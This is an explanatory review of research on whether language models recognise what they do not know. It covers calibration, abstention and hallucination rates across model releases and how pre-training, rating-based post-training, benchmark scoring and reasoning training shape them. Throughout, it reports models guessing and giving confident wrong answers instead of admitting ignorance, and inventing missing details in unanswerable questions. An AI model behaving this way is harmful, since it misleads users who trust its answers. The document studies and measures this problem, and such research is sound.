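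| Supplying a passage's missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor trained on trivia worked well on arithmetic but poorly on the other tasks, and its calibration on new tasks was often worse than its ranking. On arithmetic it ranked the questions well, but broader training still improved its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On the missing-word task it gave low probabilities to everything. Larger models generalised better, but even the largest had not learned to predict, across tasks in general, which questions it could answer.

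P(IK) did change with new information. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

It was less clear whether P(IK) reflected what a particular model had learned, because a predictor could do well on trivia just by recognising hard questions. To test this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different data and compared their P(IK) scores on questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. P(IK) therefore carried some information about the individual model, but not much.

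Later work has weakened the case that self-knowledge grows with size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which groups free-text answers by meaning instead of using the probabilities of answer letters, found that size had little effect in pre-trained models. The trend in the multiple-choice results may therefore come partly from the format, since larger models may handle lettered options better. Researchers have continued to work on P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues had tried asking models to state it in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and used the extra output instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) returns to words and trains a model so that its reply to "Do you know the answer?" matches whether it can answer. In one example, the original model correctly identified lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it did not know when the researchers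 first asked whether it knew. After the training, it answered correctly both ways.

### Questions without answers

Yin and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models could recognise their limits without any such training. Their test, SelfAware, mixes unanswerable questions with answerable ones. A program compared each reply with 16 typical expressions of uncertainty, such as "It is impossible to know", and counted a close match as a claim that the question had no answer. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of these claims.

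The results from 20 models seemed to show that both scale and post-training raised scores. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT series, larger models scored higher with all three prompt styles, and the InstructGPT models, which were trained to follow instructions, scored higher than the GPT-3 ones. Vicuna-13B, a tuned version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, beat the untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, so post-training had apparently raised the score more than a fivefold increase in size.

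Part of that gain may have come from better instruction-following. The prompt in the Vicuna comparison told the models that it was appropriate to say "The answer is unknown" when a question was unanswerable. A model trained to follow instructions is more likely to use those words, whether or not it is better at spotting unanswerable questions. Yin and colleagues also found that the gap between the largest GPT-3 model and its tuned successors shrank when the prompt included six solved examples. The untuned model seems to have had some of the ability already but to have needed examples of how to express it.

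GPT-4 scored 75.47 and two human volunteers averaged 84.93, but this is weak evidence for the clear gap the researchers saw between models and people. Both scores come from samples of 100 questions, and the volunteers' detailed results fit only a sample in which 69% of the questions were unanswerable, compared with 31% in the full test. Calling every question unanswerable would score about 82 on such a sample and about 47 on one with the full test's mix. If GPT-4's sample had the full test's mix, its score is not comparable with the volunteers'.

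SelfAware tests whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer, so even a fair comparison on it would not show whether newer models are better at recognising which facts they have not learned.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published two calibration plots showing that the model was less well calibrated after post-training. Both were based on the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the four options in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects. The calibration error was 0.007 before post-training, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 afterwards, about ten times as large.

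The plots show one model at two stages, so they isolate the effect of post-training better than any comparison of two releases could, but they don't show whether GPT-4 was worse calibrated than the model it replaced. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the two models on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. A new release can thus be much better calibrated than its predecessor even if post-training made its calibration worse.

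The plots also measure only calibration, not discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues had already briefly tested models trained on human preferences, which looked very badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions, so much of the miscalibration was general overconfidence. They warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that no single temperature could correct.

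Calibration lost in post-training can often still be repaired in more recent models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pre-trained model as a reference for a larger post-trained one, and cut the calibration error of GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0% without labelled answers. Post-training can also make confidence more reliable. Tao and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with and without post-training, and the post-trained versions had lower calibration error and higher AUROC at every size and on all three confidence signals tested. The GPT-4 plots are therefore evidence about one post-training recipe, and recipes with other training goals can have the opposite effect on confidence.

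### Fewer evasions, more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) most directly challenged the belief that self-knowledge grows with scale. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They worded each question in 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

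As expected, newer and larger models gave more correct answers. But avoidance fell steeply along the GPT series and had almost vanished by GPT-4, and plausible wrong answers replaced many of the evasions. The hallucination rate rose markedly with scale. The models also did not become much more evasive as questions got harder, so users could not count on them to decline the questions they were most likely to get wrong. Human checking did not make up for this, since volunteers asked by Zhou and colleagues to check replies often accepted wrong ones as correct. Their checking was reasonably safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

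Users actually moved from one GPT model to the next, so this study is closer to a study of upgrades than the Anthropic experiments were. The researchers also compared nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models in which both models had the same pre-training but only one was tuned. The tuned models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, so the change did not come from size or new data alone.

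"Avoidance" includes any reply that does not amount to an answer, not only "I don't know", and early models often produced text that drifted off topic. Replacing such a reply with a wrong answer is bad for a user, who may believe it, but the early model had not recognised its ignorance either. Among the tuned models, a larger share of the remaining avoidance consisted of statements that the model lacked the knowledge. Zhou and colleagues counted this as progress, though too inconsistent to offset the overall fall in avoidance. Part of the rise in the hallucination rate may also come from later models correctly answering questions that earlier ones avoided.

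This helps explain why Yin and colleagues saw improvement in some of the same model series. They used questions that often look unanswerable and counted only expressions of uncertainty, whereas Zhou and colleagues used questions with definite answers and counted every kind of non-answer. A model could easily become better at saying that nobody knows the future while also becoming more willing to guess the largest city near Toronto.

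The paper's models were already old when it appeared. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), outside experts noted that it did not test OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. One of them had tried some of the paper's examples on a preview of o1 and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. Another doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or addition. Zhou and colleagues separately collected dozens of examples from models that the paper could not cover, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The problems in these examples include errors on easy questions, attempts at questions beyond a model's ability, and results that change with the wording. Neither the expert's trial nor these examples show how often such failures occur.

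Larger tests since then still do not show that self-knowledge consistently grows with model size. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at declining to answer up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version invented answers substantially more often. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also did worse than smaller Llama 3 models, and in some cases the largest models did worse than the smallest.

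The length of a reply may also matter. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how far models fall short of a stronger one as they write. Larger models began with a much smaller gap in knowledge, but the gap widened faster as the reply went on. The early experiments mostly used questions that called for a letter, a name or a number, so they could not have found this widening.

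## Do the models of 2025 and 2026 recognise their ignorance better than their predecessors?

Newer models nearly always answer more factual questions correctly than the ones they replaced, and their stated confidence often fits their accuracy better. But not all of them are better at recognising the questions they still can't answer. Some recent releases decline most of those questions, while others guess at least as often as the models before them.

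To show a change between two releases, researchers have to test both with the same questions, instructions and grading. This rules out many comparisons, including some between results reported under the same test name.

### Knowing more

When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, 33 of the 36 models they tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, while xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Jackson and colleagues later published further results for the original 6,000 questions, in which GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score, 33.

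More recent training data explains little of this rise, because fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became public in 2025. The choice of questions may explain some of it. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. They were therefore more likely to keep questions that the models of 2025 happened to miss, and a later model would do somewhat better on those even if it knew no more in general. But a gain of 18 points is probably too large to come from selection alone.

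Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, launched version 1.1 in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 39% and 4.8, because the two versions contain different questions. The newer version lacks the easiest questions, so results have clearly improved, but the scores don't measure by how much.

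The new version can also be used to check for memorisation. Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. If they had, their models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was only 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

### Declining more

The leading models differ enormously in how often they guess when they lack an answer. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its two headline figures, 79 and 67. The model answered 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67), which is 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. Since both figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The same calculation gives 59% and 57% for the next two lower settings of reasoning effort, so more effort raised accuracy slightly without obviously changing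 the rate.

Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so the model gives wrong answers to at most about 4 in 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. That accuracy is at most about 65%, because at a 4% rate anything higher would give the model a net score above 64, the third-best score.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | at most about 65 |
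| Wrong | about 12 | at most about 4 |
| Declined or partly right | about 9 | at least about 33 |

Fable has the higher net score because it answers more questions correctly, although Carbon declines to answer more often. If each error deducted three points instead of one, Fable's score would fall to 43, and Carbon would beat it with any accuracy above about 49%.

The figures can't show which of the two is better at recognising its ignorance. Carbon might be excellent at recognising which answers it doesn't know, or it might be so cautious that it declines at the slightest doubt, including on many questions it would have answered correctly. Researchers would need a second run like the one behind the Refusal Index to distinguish between these explanations.

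The third-lowest rate on the new version, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. Suppose a model that small knows the answers to 5 questions in 100. If it declines by default, it will be right to decline 95% of the time, and it can reach a very low hallucination rate without being able to tell which questions it can answer. A model that knows 80 answers in 100 would lose most of its right answers by declining by default. A low rate is therefore much more impressive in a model that also has high accuracy.

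Comparisons between one company's models are more informative, if the questions stay the same. On the original 6,000 questions, xAI's rate fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20. OpenAI's rate fell and later rose. GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. GPT-5.1's rate must have been below about 65%, since it gave more right answers than wrong ones and no model in the launch results had an accuracy above 39%. GPT-5.5, with 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, had a rate of about 86%.

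GPT-5.5 still gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, on about 37% of all questions compared with 49%. But when it didn't know the answer, it was at least as likely as GPT-5 to give a false one. Some of the difference in rates may be because GPT-5.5 learned answers that GPT-5 had declined to give, but there is no sign that it became better at declining the questions it still couldn't answer.

Google's models seem to have changed the most. Jackson and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at launch was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which puts it at around 80% or higher. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, but it was measured on the newer version of the test, so the exact difference means little. Still, the rate excludes right answers, so removing questions that nearly every model gets right could hardly have caused such a large drop.

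### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model that answers every question can still show that it recognises its ignorance by giving its wrong answers lower confidence. *Confidence Bench* provides the best evidence on this for successive releases, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked every model the same questions and ran each one three times.

The Brier score (lower is better) also improves with accuracy, so the table compares each model's score with the one it would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

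| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score at constant confidence | Improvement on constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 32% |
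| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |

The Brier score improved at all five steps from one release to the next, and so did the margin over constant confidence. Greater accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation. The clearest case is the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, where accuracy fell slightly while the Brier score improved by about a fifth. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, calibration error stayed about the same (0.124 and 0.141, with some variation between runs), so most of that gain must have come from better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

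ffrench-Constant and colleagues nevertheless conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score of all, 0.367, and did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is a small model, and the study included no earlier Flash-Lite to compare it with. The result is a warning to a customer who moves to a newer but smaller model, and it doesn't show that any product line got worse.

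They also found that larger models within a generation did better. Opus beat Sonnet at each release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's models followed this pattern less consistently. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting, but at low reasoning effort it scored 0.141, worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133).

Only a quarter of these questions test recall of a text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The rest cover spatial puzzles, calculations and facts that a model is unlikely to have learned. A model may detect an error in a calculation but miss a date it has invented, so the five improvements may not carry over fully to factual questions.

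Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, did test factual questions, with less encouraging results. They examined whether models know what their training period covers. This matters in finance, where analysts test a model's forecasts on past events and need to be sure that it doesn't already know the outcome. The researchers assembled 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model picked the right value from a short list. In another, it picked a value together with a claim that it did or did not know it. They measured knowledge on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

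GPT-4o answered 50% of these correctly and GPT-5 answered 76%. GPT-5's claims to know were also more trustworthy, since it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. But its "I don't know" was much less informative. GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, while GPT-4o was right on 34%, not far above guessing.

Qian and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on facts it claimed to know with its accuracy on facts it claimed not to know. They made the comparison within short historical periods, so that a model couldn't do well just by knowing roughly when its training data ended. The difference was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-5. GPT-5 knew far more, but by this measure it was worse at saying which facts it knew.

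GPT-5 mostly erred by understating what it knew. On share prices it was right 59% of the time but claimed knowledge only 5% of the time. A model that says "I don't know" and then picks the right price has not hallucinated, and it may be unsure, since a 61% chance of being right is far from certain. GPT-5 always disclaimed knowledge of facts dated after its knowledge cutoff. But if an analyst kept only the facts that GPT-5 disclaimed, the model would still already know the outcome of many supposed forecasts.

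The timing of the claims did improve. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to know both ended in the third quarter of 2024. GPT-4o kept claiming to know for one quarter after its accuracy had collapsed, or for six under a different threshold. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, did so for seven quarters. But the claims depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to predict each value as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

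In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models released up to 2025 the same 15-part test, and report that more advanced models tend to do better. The overall score is weak evidence about self-knowledge because it also covers skills such as planning and understanding social customs. One part tests self-knowledge directly. After answering a hard science question, the model says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it, and scores a point if its answer was right and it said yes, or its answer was wrong and it said no. But a model that always says yes gets a score equal to its accuracy, so once a model answers more than half of the questions correctly, it can gain points on this part just by learning more. Most models still did considerably worse than the study's 36 human participants on the tests of metacognition, which include a test of calibration.

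### Matching confidence to accuracy

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports the largest improvement in calibration. GPT-4o's average confidence was 60 percentage points above its accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 1 point above. DeepSeek V4, also a newer model, was 65 points too confident, so the study attributes the improvement to particular developers rather than to time.

All these results rest on three short texts in which students aged 17, 28 and 45 describe happiness. The near-perfect match between confidence and accuracy may also be partly luck. It comes from the plain version of the task, where GPT-5.6 Sol was 63% accurate. When the prompt added that writers may adapt their style to their audience, accuracy rose to 84%. The model's confidence averaged only 62% across all versions of the matching task, so its confidence was probably well below its accuracy when the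 prompt included that sentence.

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence also had practically no correlation with whether an answer was correct (−0.015). GPT-4o's correlation was −0.273, so the older model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The newer model's confidence would give users a much more accurate impression of how often it is right, but would not help them find the wrong answers.

A more general problem with comparing two models' overconfidence on one test is that overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. People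 show the same pattern, and the simplest explanation is that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

A stronger model finds a given test easier, so its overconfidence on that test should shrink even if it has the same habits as its predecessor. GPT-4o did no better than chance at matching the students' texts, and overconfidence should be greatest when accuracy is that low. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was not that low.

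Michael and colleagues designed a test that largely avoids this problem. They gave each model a person's sex and a minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for every guess. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time, and nearly all the models came close to this limit. Differences in their confidence therefore have little to do with differences in knowledge.

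| Model | Chance of being right | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| OpenAI o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 |

OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were both much better calibrated than the older chat models from the same companies, with almost no difference in accuracy. Both are reasoning models, so the improvement could come from reasoning or from other changes in the newer releases. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which are both reasoning models, calibration got slightly worse. Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident, and its confidence varied less with the difficulty of the question.

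When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. This was the hardest version of the task, and their confidence partly reflected that. It was well below its usual level but still far too high.

The most recent comparison on a fixed test uses images. In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 198 portraits in June 2026, and five new models about four weeks later, in July. Each model classified each portrait as a real photograph or not and gave its confidence. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but the July models' average confidence was between 6 points below their accuracy and 3 points above it. GPT-5.5 had been about 7 points underconfident, and GPT-5.6 Sol was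 almost exactly calibrated.

The July models were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For most of the June models, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by no more than 2 points. Average confidence was higher for right answers by 8.5 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.3 points in Claude Fable 5. These differences are still small for a user who wants to find the errors.

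The five July models came from only three companies, two of them leading American developers, while the June group included small and inexpensive models from eight companies. Much of the difference between the months could therefore come from which models were in each group. The results also depend on the four labelled example portraits each model saw before the test. GPT-5.5's accuracy ranged from 72% to 89% depending on which examples the researchers used. If its confidence stayed the same, it would have been underconfident with one set of examples and overconfident with another.

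The study's full title says that models have not overtaken "calibration", but it uses the word in a different sense, to mean an even balance between calling portraits real and calling them fake. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-generated portrait but also called almost a quarter of the real photographs fake. Almost none of the models' explanations of their answers expressed any uncertainty, whereas about half of the human participants in an earlier study said they relied partly on feeling or intuition.

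### What the developers report

Developers could settle some of these questions, since they have both the old and the new model and full access to their probabilities, but they seldom publish the results. GPT-4's technical report included calibration curves. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released after GPT-4, and none of the reports they list contains a measure of calibration. The list covers OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's up to Claude 4.6, Google's up to Gemini 3 Pro, and models from Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and others, but not the newest models, such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

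Outside researchers can only partly fill this gap. They can ask a model for its confidence, as the studies above do. But without access to a closed model's pre-trained version, they can't compare the model before and after post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Reports on hallucination and abstention are more common, but they don't all describe progress. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often than o4-mini, with almost no change in accuracy. Anthropic describes hallucination as markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But it also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

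High accuracy can hide this kind of change. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a walkthrough of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model answered 70.8% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience and 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, Google's version of SimpleQA. These scores measure how much the model knows. Working out how often it guesses on the remaining 30% requires its share of wrong answers, which the walkthrough gives only for a different test, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of those questions wrongly, the lowest share among the models compared.

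Hu and colleagues reject the idea that calibration improves automatically as models get more capable. The research they cite, like some of the earlier work on pre-trained models, found no benefit from size. That is good evidence against an automatic effect of size, but it doesn't show what happens when a company replaces one commercial model with another. In *Confidence Bench*, confidence became more useful at each of the five steps. The exceptions elsewhere, including GPT-5.5's guessing, Sonnet 4's slight loss of calibration and the lower net score of Mythos 5.1, support a narrower form of Hu and colleagues' argument. A company has to measure whether its new model recognises its ignorance, because it can't infer this from the release date or the accuracy score.

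## Why would an upgrade make a model better or worse at recognising its ignorance?

An upgrade can change the text a model learns from, the ratings and tests that guide its post-training, and how long it reasons before it answers. Some of these changes improve the model's ability to recognise what it does not know and others damage it, which would explain why this ability has improved in some releases and declined in others.

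### Learning to predict text

In pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty that depends on the probability $q$ it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is $-\ln q$, which is small if the model expected that token and large if it did not. Suppose a phrase in the training data continues with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. If the model gives the first word a probability of $q$ and the second $1-q$, its average penalty is

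$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7. It rises to 0.69 if the model gives each word 50%, and to 0.76 if it gives the first word 90%. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the loss, so pre-training favours probabilities that match the data.

Kalai and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole statements. They take all the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and define $\delta$ as the gap between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training distribution. If the model produces them too often, scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce its penalty, so training should leave $\delta$ close to zero. This is a weak kind of calibration, since it checks only one threshold and even a model that gives every statement the same probability would pass. But the argument helps explain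 why models are often well calibrated before post-training, as GPT-4 was.

A pre-trained model that knows nothing about a person should spread its probability over all 365 possible birthdays. Its ignorance then shows in its probabilities, but it still writes down a date, because that is how such sentences usually continue. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often this kind of model produces errors:

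$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The misclassification rate comes from using the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of plausible valid and plausible false statements. A birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the second term is tiny. A model that can't tell true dates from false ones misclassifies about half of them, and nearly every birthday it states will be wrong. The limit holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of people saying they don't know.

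It also follows that a model that avoids these errors must have a large $\delta$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text would suggest. A model can therefore lose some calibration in post-training while getting better at recognising its ignorance. This argument doesn't apply to GPT-4's loss of calibration, though, because OpenAI measured that on multiple-choice questions, where the model was only choosing between four letters.

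Some errors come from doing a task badly rather than from missing a fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. An upgrade can remove errors like this by making the model better at the task, but the new model still can't work out a birthday it never learned. Unlearned facts may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

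### What raters and tests reward

Post-training usually replaces the penalty for bad predictions with a reward for replies that raters or grading programs prefer. If they prefer confident replies, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it knows the answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rewards are not proper scoring rules. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, favour reporting confidence honestly.

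Automatic graders can make models more likely to guess than admit ignorance. WildBench, a test based on real conversations, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a partly invented answer.

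But training on ratings doesn't always make models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, such as how much medicine to give a dog at a certain dose per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, points out the problem or expresses uncertainty.

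The researchers followed Tülu 3, whose developers published its checkpoints, through post-training. Training on example replies and then on preferences between replies mostly increased abstention. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply after training on example replies, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that rewarding clearly right answers teaches a model little about questions without such answers.

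Kalai and colleagues see the same problem in the tests that developers use to compare models. When only right answers earn points, even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is a better choice than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for abstaining. The other nine include SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions.

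Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right should answer if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the test needs $L/(1+L) = t$, which gives

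$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, but the 2026 paper has 3.) A model that is 80% sure would score $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering. One that is 60% sure would average $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. For $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points.

Penalising errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that developers should use this scoring in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. Without a stated penalty, a model cannot adjust its caution to the test, and no single level of caution is best for every test.

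The 2026 paper shows how the choice of score can affect a developer's decisions. In its test of a simple safeguard, four models answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
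| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

For all four models, a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard, while one who cared about net score would adopt it.

When the questions stated the scoring, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. These models would presumably need training to respond properly to a stated penalty.

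The argument proves that most tests reward guessing, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those tests. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with scoring that rewards guessing and once with scoring that doesn't.

### Training models to reason

Developers teach a model to reason at length by having it imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, by rewarding it for reaching right answers, or both. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. In the table, R1-Distill was trained by imitation, starting from the same pre-trained model as Qwen2.5-32B, and Skywork is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, though not a direct continuation of it. The maths problems come from the AIME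 competition, and the last column gives the total number of questions each model declined on two factual tests, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

| Model | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, SimpleQA | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 | 0.623 | 5.3% | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.702 | 7.3% | 76 |
| Skywork-32B | 0.183 | 0.624 | 6.8% | 63 |
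| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.515 | 21.4% | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.324 | 29.7% | 81 |

On maths, reasoning made the models much better calibrated. It also made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.695 for Qwen to 0.928 for Skywork. On SimpleQA, AUROC was 0.615 for both. The reasoning models almost stopped declining factual questions. Skywork correctly answered only about 3% of the questions that Qwen had declined, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 11% of those that DeepSeek-V3 had declined.

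The large fall in abstention has two other possible explanations. First, the prompt asked each model for its "best guess" and a confidence score, so a model that declined was arguably not following the instructions. Second, the R1-Distill models started from pre-trained models and never had the general post-training that Qwen's assistant version received, so they may never have learned to decline, rather than forgetting how as they learned to reason. The prompt's wording is less of a problem for the confidence scores, which improved on SimpleQA only for DeepSeek.

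AbstentionBench avoids the second problem because its two reasoning models both started from finished assistants. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, where the training had made the models more accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues had made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting necessary information, and the models often invented what was missing. When one of the two models, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

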